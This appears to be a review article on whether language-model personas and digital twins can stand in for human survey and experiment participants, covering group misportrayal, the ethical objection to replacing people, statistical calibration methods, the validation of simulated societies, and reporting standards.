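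In *Probable but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) compared successive releases by having 47 models answer a questionnaire as Lithuanian employees and scoring how closely each simulated sample resembled the real one. In none of ten product lines did the newest release clearly beat earlier ones, and in five it was clearly worse. GPT-6.1-Sol ranked last. The score combines several properties, so it doesn't measure flattening alone. The models also did very little reasoning before they answered.

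Flattening can erase group differences as well as exaggerate them into stereotypes. In Bang and colleagues' surveys, party had far too much influence on opinions. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 1,144 personas, each with 26 attributes, and tested them on moral dilemmas. Here, a persona's politics explained at most 0.5% of the variation in any model's answers. Qwen3-4B gave the same answer to 17 of the 131 dilemmas under all 1,144 personas. Adding more personas didn't help, and the extra role-play training they examined generally made simulated personalities less varied.

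A model can still be useful for comparing groups. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), simulated respondents agreed with one another far more than people did. But for three of the four group differences tested, their answers predicted which questions would divide people. None of these 2026 studies had outsiders imitate a group in their own words, so it is still unclear whether newer models misportray groups less.

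### The objection to replacing people

Wang and colleagues think that replacing people would raise ethical problems even if a model portrayed every group accurately. Put step by step, their argument is roughly this:

1. Members of a group know things from experience that outsiders can't fully know. On a question such as what it is like to be blind, they have an authority that nobody else has.
2. Research affects how others see a group and what institutions do for it, so taking part gives members some say in both.
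3. A persona gives them no say, because no member chooses its words or can correct them.
4. Replacing members with personas therefore takes that say away, which is worst for groups that others have a history of speaking for.

Disability is their main example of such a history. Autistic people have often asked for accommodation and less stigma, while relatives and carers speaking on their behalf have pressed for medical treatment. Designers have tested products on blindfolded sighted people, who don't get around the way blind people do.

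The argument against replacing people with simulated personas is strongest for open questions about people's own lives. It is weaker for an ordinary opinion poll, where researchers choose the questions and publish an average, so each participant has little say. It hardly applies to toothpaste ratings. Wang and colleagues draw a similar distinction and object most to replacing people when the question is about the identity itself.

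They also accept that a simulation can supplement research with people. Using personas only to find badly worded questions before real participants see them, as Hazra and colleagues' tool does, doesn't deprive anyone of a say in the research.

Research in which nobody would otherwise be asked is a harder case. Hullman and colleagues describe proposals to simulate small minorities, elites and people of the past. Simulating people who have died doesn't take away their chance to participate. But whether researchers would otherwise recruit living people depends on the budget, and a cheap simulation makes it easier to decide that recruiting them costs too much. Errors are also hardest to detect for small groups, because checking the simulated answers requires asking the people who weren't recruited.

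*From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) offers a different defence. When researchers can't recruit members of a group, they may ask outsiders to judge on its behalf, and outsiders make mistakes too. People were noticeably worse at predicting the judgements of the other gender than those of their own, while the error of GPT-OSS, an open model with 120 billion parameters, stayed fairly stable. This is a good reason to prefer a model to outsiders if the model is also more accurate for the group in question. It doesn't answer the objection about having a say, because members have no say whether outsiders or a model judges for them.

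Finally, taking part can harm participants, for instance if they have to read and label hundreds of racist messages. Wang and colleagues accept this as a possible reason to use a model, and labelling offensive messages is also the task where they found no misportrayal. But deciding for a group that a task would be too distressing is another way of speaking for it. Researchers could ask some of its members whether they would rather do the labelling themselves.

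## When a simulated result counts as evidence about people

A researcher who simulates a group of people needs some reason to believe the results. Hullman and colleagues compare two ways of getting one. In heuristic validation, the researcher shows that a model's answers resembled people's in earlier studies, then runs a new study on the model alone. In statistical calibration, the researcher puts the new questions to both the model and some real people, measures how far the model's answers are from theirs, and corrects for the difference.

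The best-known results, such as the 85% figure for agents built from interviews, are evidence that simulated responses can resemble those of real people. They support a new simulation only if the new study is similar to the earlier ones in the ways that matter.

### What resemblance has to assume

Hullman and colleagues take the necessary conditions from a 2025 analysis by Ludwig and colleagues. One is that the model's training data didn't include the situations the researcher is studying or wants to generalise to. The other is that the model's errors are unrelated to whatever the researcher is studying. Even a very accurate model can fail this second condition, as in this invented example about donations to charity:

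| | Democrats | Republicans | Everyone | Difference between parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | $20 | $24 | $22 | $4 |
| Model | $22 | $22 | $22 | $0 |

The model is never off by more than $2 and gets the overall average exactly right, but a study that used its answers to measure how party affects giving would find no effect.

Hullman and colleagues describe a computer simulation by Egami and colleagues in which a model's labels were 90% accurate, but an estimate based on them was off by about 30%. The 95% confidence intervals, which should contain the true value 95% of the time, did so only about 40% of the time.

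A model can also match people closely on one subject and less closely on another. In Cui and colleagues' collection of psychology and management experiments, the share of main effects that the simulations reproduced fell from 77% to 42% when the study concerned a socially sensitive topic such as race or gender. Testing the model only on ordinary workplace scenarios would not have revealed this drop.

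A researcher can make the first assumption safer by deciding in advance which situations count as similar. Benjamin Manning and John Horton did this with economic games. They listed every combination of features such as the number of players and the size of the payoffs, then compared the model with people on a random sample of the resulting games. Accuracy on that sample is a fair estimate for the whole list, even if the model has memorised some of the games. They chose their prompts using one part of the sample and measured accuracy on the other, so that they couldn't fit the prompts to the games used for testing.

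The second assumption, that the errors are unrelated to party, is much harder to defend. To show that it holds, a researcher needs data on real donations from Democrats and Republicans, and a researcher with enough of that data no longer needs the simulation.

### The correction

Calibration uses real people's answers to correct a simulated result. Suppose 10,000 personas represent a country's adults, and 60% of them support a policy. The researcher also asks 1,000 real people and builds a persona of each in the same way. Of the real people, 48% support the policy, while 59% of their personas do. The model therefore overstates support by 11 points, and the corrected estimate is 60 − 11 = 49%.

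In general, with *f* for a simulated answer and *Y* for a real one,

corrected average = average of *f* over all personas + average of (*Y* − *f*) over the real people

On average, the first term equals the model's mean answer and the second equals the true mean minus the model's mean answer. The model's mean cancels out, so calibration, unlike reliance on resemblance, gives an unbiased estimate however wrong the model is.

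The 1,000 real people would give an unbiased estimate on their own, so the simulation is useful only if it makes the estimate more precise. With a very large number of personas, nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the second term, whose variance is the variance of *Y* − *f* divided by the number of real people. If real and simulated answers both have variance σ² and correlate at *r* across people, the variance of *Y* − *f* is 2σ²(1 − *r*). At *r* = 0.2 that is 1.6σ², compared with σ² for the real answers, so the corrected estimate would be much less precise than one based on the real answers alone.

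The remedy is to give the simulated answers a weight, λ:

corrected average = λ × average of *f* over all personas + average of (*Y* − λ*f*) over the real people

The model's mean still cancels. The variance is now

(σ_Y² − 2λ*r*σ_Yσ_f + λ²σ_f²) / *n*

where *n* is the number of real people and σ_Y and σ_f are the standard deviations of the real and simulated answers. This is smallest when λ = *r*σ_Y/σ_f, and putting that value back into the formula gives

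variance = (σ_Y² / *n*) × (1 − *r*²)

The first bracket is the variance from the real people alone, so *r*² is the share of that variance that the simulation removes.

With equal spreads and *r* = 0.2, the best weight in the example is 0.2, and the estimate becomes 0.2 × 60 + (48 − 0.2 × 59) = 48.2%. The recruited people's personas were slightly less supportive than personas in general (59% against 60%), which suggests that the recruits themselves were slightly less supportive than people in general. The formula therefore raises the human result from 48% to 48.2%.

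### How many people a simulation saves

The number of people needed falls in proportion to 1 − *r*²:

| Correlation between people and their personas | People who do the work of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 990 |
| 0.2 | 960 |
| 0.5 | 750 |
| 0.7 | 510 |
| 0.9 | 190 |

When Peng and colleagues tested digital twins on new questions, the twins' answers had an average correlation of about 0.2 with those of the people they simulated, so using them would let a study that needs 1,000 participants recruit roughly 40 fewer.

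These figures assume an unlimited supply of personas. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) gives the saving as *r*² / (1 + *n*/*N*) for a study with *n* real people and *N* personas. With ten personas for each real person, a study gets 91% of the possible saving, and with one for each it gets half. The saving can't exceed *r*² however many personas are added, so it stays small when *r* is low.

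The gains in practice have been modest. Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025), in *The Mixed Subjects Design*, proposed treating human responses as the gold standard and model predictions as possibly informative extra observations. According to Hullman and colleagues, the study added 100,000 predicted decisions to 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas. The result was at most as precise as 11,275 human decisions would have been, which implies a correlation of about 0.35 between predicted and human decisions. Another team gained up to 14% on two large social surveys.

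Better models could raise these numbers, but people's inconsistency limits how far. If answers on two occasions correlate at 0.5 because of random fluctuation, a simulation that captured everything stable about each person would reach an *r* of only √0.5, or 0.71, and could at best halve the number of people a study needs. Jessica Hullman points out in a blog post, *Validating language models as study participants* (2025), that the same statistical methods work better when a model labels texts, for example by rating how empathetic a transcript is. This is because human raters agree with each other more than survey respondents agree with their own earlier answers. Researchers shouldn't expect the savings reported for labelling to carry over to simulated people.

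### Why the correlation across experiments is the wrong one

The uncertainty that the formula describes comes from differences between people within one study. A correlation across experiments is the wrong input because it compares averages, in which those differences have already cancelled out. For example, simulated and human effects correlated at 0.85 across 70 survey experiments. Putting 0.85 into the formula would misleadingly suggest that about 280 people can give as precise an estimate as 1,000.

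Treatment effects create a subtler version of the same mistake. In this invented experiment, four people read a message and four others don't, and each person has a digital twin:

| | Without the message | With the message |
|---|---|---|
| People's answers | 2, 4, 2, 4 | 6, 8, 6, 8 |
| Their twins' answers | 2, 2, 4, 4 | 6, 6, 8, 8 |

The message raises the average answer by 4 points among both people and their simulated twins. Within each condition, a person's answer is unrelated to their twin's, so using the twins doesn't reduce the number of people needed. The correlation across all eight pairs is 0.8, but only because the message raised everybody's answers. Relying on that figure would lead to the wrong conclusion that 360 people can replace 1,000.

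An estimated treatment effect is uncertain because one condition may, by chance, get unusually enthusiastic people. Simulated twins reduce this uncertainty only if their answers show that those people were unusual. For treatment effects, *r* therefore has to be the correlation within each condition.

Wang and colleagues (2025) calculated this for 12 experiments on judgement from the Twin-2K-500 dataset, using the original twins made with GPT-4.1-mini. One tested framing, the tendency to choose differently when the same options are described as gains or as losses. The twins reproduced the effect fairly well, at 0.94 standard deviations compared with 0.76 for people, but the correlation within conditions was 0.003. In the experiment with the highest correlation, 0.26, the twins' effect was in the wrong direction. Reproducing an effect and predicting who will answer high or low are therefore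 separate, and only the second reduces the number of participants a study needs.

The median correlation was 0.028. Wang and colleagues also asked whether twins could make up for the missing participants in a study that had recruited only 90% of its planned sample. This would require a correlation of about 0.32, which none of the 12 experiments reached.

They then studied how much Democrats and Republicans overestimate each other's hostility, a subject that should have suited the twins better because a person's party matters directly. The average correlation rose to 0.19 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.22 for GPT-5.4 (2026), still only enough to reduce the number of human participants needed by about 5%. Qwen3.8 came closer than GPT-5.4 to the average human results but had a lower correlation, 0.19. Newer models matched the human averages better in all three model families, but in the Qwen family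 the correlation fell slightly.

To correct a simulated effect, a researcher corrects the average in each condition separately and then subtracts one from the other. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (Van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) develops several versions of this method. The most efficient ones run each persona through both conditions. A persona that tends to give high answers will do so in both, so subtracting one answer from the other cancels this tendency, and the study needs fewer personas.

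*Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (2026), a software guide, includes an example with a budget of $5,000, where a human answer costs $5 and a simulated one costs a cent. The budget would pay for answers from 1,000 people, or from 970 people and 7,500 personas. According to the guide, the second option would give an estimate as precise as one from about 1,900 people. But the guide uses artificial data in which simulated and real answers correlate at 0.64 in one condition and 0.77 in the other. At a correlation of 0.2, the second option would be at most as precise as surveying 1,010 people, which hardly justifies the extra work.

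### How calibration fails

Calibration also relies on assumptions, but a researcher can check most of them. The real people must come from the population the personas represent. If the personas represent a whole country but the real people are all psychology students, the corrected result is an estimate for psychology students. Weighting the students to resemble the country can help, but only if the weights account for the differences that affect the result.

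Applying an old correction to a new population is also risky. Wang and colleagues measured the models' errors about partisan hostility in one sample and used them to correct predictions for another. With 500 human answers, the average distance from the original human results fell from 47 points to 3 for GPT-4.1-mini and from 26 to 4 for GPT-5.4. GPT-4.1-mini started out worse but ended up just as close, because the human answers had removed its average error. But nobody had asked the second sample these questions, so there is no way to tell whether the corrected predictions were right for them.

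Another mistake is to adjust a prompt and measure its accuracy using the same people. If a researcher rewrites a prompt until the personas' answers match those of 200 participants, the remaining gap for those 200 will be smaller than the gap for everyone else. The researcher has to measure the gap on people whose answers weren't used to train the model or choose the prompt. The model and prompt must also stay the same throughout the study, but a company may update its model partway through.

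Small samples make the estimated gap and weight unreliable. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) found that formulas for planning such studies worked well in simulations except with fewer than about 20 people. Hullman and colleagues also warn that "unbiased" describes the average over many studies, so any single corrected estimate can still be wrong. They ask whether a researcher who has recruited enough people to estimate the gap well could have used those people's answers without the simulation. With the correlations found so far, those answers will often have been enough. The method makes most sense when participants are expensive and the stakes are high, as in some health research, where even a 10% saving is worth having.

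No correction can add information about individuals that a simulation lacks. Zhang and Ma adjusted digital twins' personality answers to match the distribution of people's answers, but this consistently lowered the correlation between people and their twins on individual questions. A gentler correction removed the average error on each question but left those correlations almost unchanged.

### When the claim is about a process

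The formula is of little use for a simulated society. It requires comparing many people's real and simulated answers, but a simulated town has one history and usually no real counterpart. The town's agents also influence one another. If they share rumours 10% too often, subtracting 10% from the final number who heard a rumour won't fix the result, because each extra sharer has already led others to share it.

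A researcher who builds such a society usually wants to know how something happens, for example whether a social media feed that favours popular posts helps rumours spread. Larooij and Törnberg call validation the central challenge for this work. Of the 35 simulations they reviewed, 22 relied mainly on subjective judgement for validation. About half included some objective comparison with outside evidence, such as real posts or earlier experimental results, but the comparison often had little to do with the simulation's purpose. Showing that simulated posts read like real ones, for instance, does not show how a feed affects the spread of rumours. A better check would compare how readily agents and people share a post after seeing it from one friend, three friends or a stranger.

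Most of the 35 also reported a single run. Cost is part of the reason. Larooij and Törnberg calculate that a fairly simple simulation, with 100 agents, would have cost $5 per run on OpenAI's cheapest model in June 2025 and $100 on GPT-4.1. Trying ten values of each of two settings, ten times over, takes 1,000 runs, which comes to $5,000 or $100,000. (They give half a million dollars for the second figure, apparently by mistake.)

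One proposed minimum standard has three parts. The simulation must be checked on the outcome or mechanism it is meant to explain. The check must use data from people. The result must hold over several runs and, where possible, under different settings.

Some researchers doubt that many current simulations could contribute to social science even as thought experiments, which is a low bar. Schelling's model of segregation is useful because anyone can see why the neighbourhoods divide. A society simulated with a language model comes with no such explanation, so it needs stronger evidence of realism, which it usually lacks.

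Some checks inside a simulation take little effort and catch mistakes. In the study of how personalities affect a society's arguments, Bin Tareaf varied seven features of the design to see whether effects changed direction, and repeated a main result with a second family of models. One measure of polarisation gave different results in the two families. Results from the neutral topic that every society discussed showed that the difference came from the models' general style of answering, not from polarisation. Four measures of polarisation seemed at first to predict how accurate a society's collective judgements were, but only one of these relationships held after a statistical adjustment, and Bin Tareaf withdrew the other three.

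As Larooij and Törnberg point out, such tests don't show that a simulation resembles the world. To test the process itself, researchers have to compare individual steps with human behaviour, such as how a player reacts when a neighbour defects. If they have assigned agents hidden preferences, as in the simulated job negotiations, they can also check whether the other agents work these out and whether people given the same transcript do better or worse.

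### Using simulations to choose what to study

Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* that researchers can already use simulations for pilot studies and for exploratory studies, which look for ideas worth testing. A false lead does little harm at this stage because the real study will later be run with people. The last application they list is replacing people altogether, particularly for questions that no experiment could answer, such as the effect of a large change in government policy.

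"LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method" argues that five obstacles to simulating people can be overcome: too little variety, systematic errors about particular groups, a tendency to please the user, human-like answers produced by an unhuman process, and failure in unfamiliar situations. Some solutions conflict with what developers want from an assistant. For example, a model that avoids stereotypes might simulate equal numbers of male and female chief executives. This would be admirable in an assistant, but it would make a study of business leaders inaccurate, since about 90% of the chief executives of the largest American companies were men in 2024.

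Anthis and colleagues also suggest asking a model to forecast people's answers as an expert instead of playing a participant. This fits the finding that instruction-tuned models estimate a population's opinions better than they simulate them.

Hullman and colleagues agree that exploratory use is less risky, but they doubt it will save as much effort as its supporters hope. Social scientists mostly look for small effects, and most new ideas don't work. Suppose a researcher has 100 ideas, of which 10 would have an effect on people. At the highest rates in Cui and colleagues' project, a simulation would select 81% of the ideas that would work (about 8) and 83% of those that wouldn't (about 75 out of 90). About one in ten of the selected ideas would work, the same as before.

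Ranking ideas by the size of their simulated effects should work better than selecting every idea with a significant effect, though the ranking will be least reliable where effects are small. In four simulated experiments by Manning and colleagues, the model correctly predicted the direction of 10 of 12 effects, and both mistakes were on smaller effects. A small pilot study with people isn't very reliable either, because a few unusual participants can produce an effect by chance. Repeating a simulation removes that kind of noise but not any bias in the model.

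The 70 survey experiments are the strongest evidence for this use, but Anthis and colleagues note that nobody had reported how well GPT-4 predicted the effects that human forecasters got wrong. Those are the effects a scientist would most like to discover, and a model that mainly reproduces what people expect would predict them badly.

When researchers drop an idea because of a misleading simulation, the mistake also goes unnoticed, because no one tests the idea on people. More broadly, researchers may drift towards questions that suit simulation, such as how people react to written messages, and away from those that depend on tone of voice or on what people do in the street. Hullman and colleagues cite a warning by Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett that scientists could then believe they were exploring every possible hypothesis when they were exploring only some of them.

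Hullman and colleagues suggest some uses that don't require a model to predict how people behave. A researcher could have the model generate awkward but possible datasets, for instance one in which a treatment helps half of the participants and harms the rest, and check whether the planned analysis would detect this.

### What researchers should report

Researchers have not agreed on a standard for reporting simulated results. *Arti-“fickle” Intelligence* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) proposes guidelines for establishing when a model has succeeded or failed at a task and what researchers can infer from the result. Lisa Argyle also led the study that introduced simulated survey samples, so sceptics are not the only ones calling for stricter rules.

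To judge a simulated result, readers need the exact model, date, prompts and settings, since any of these can change it. They also need to know how many other versions of the simulation the researchers tried. If the researchers make a claim about individuals, or claim that simulation reduces the number of human participants a study needs, they should report the correlation between people and their personas within each condition, and the score of a model that had no information about the person.

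Anthis and colleagues recommend that researchers publish a simulation's predictions before collecting human data, ideally together with forecasts by human experts. As of mid-2025, they had not seen anyone do this. Verasight came close when it published frozen forecasts for the 2026 Senate elections alongside the same day's polling averages.

Researchers should report exploratory simulations too. A laboratory that simulates 50 interventions and tests five on people usually publishes results for only those five. If it also published the simulated ranking, other researchers could compare it with the human results and, after enough studies, learn how far to trust such rankings in each field. Testing a few low-ranked interventions on people would help estimate how many effective ones the simulations miss.
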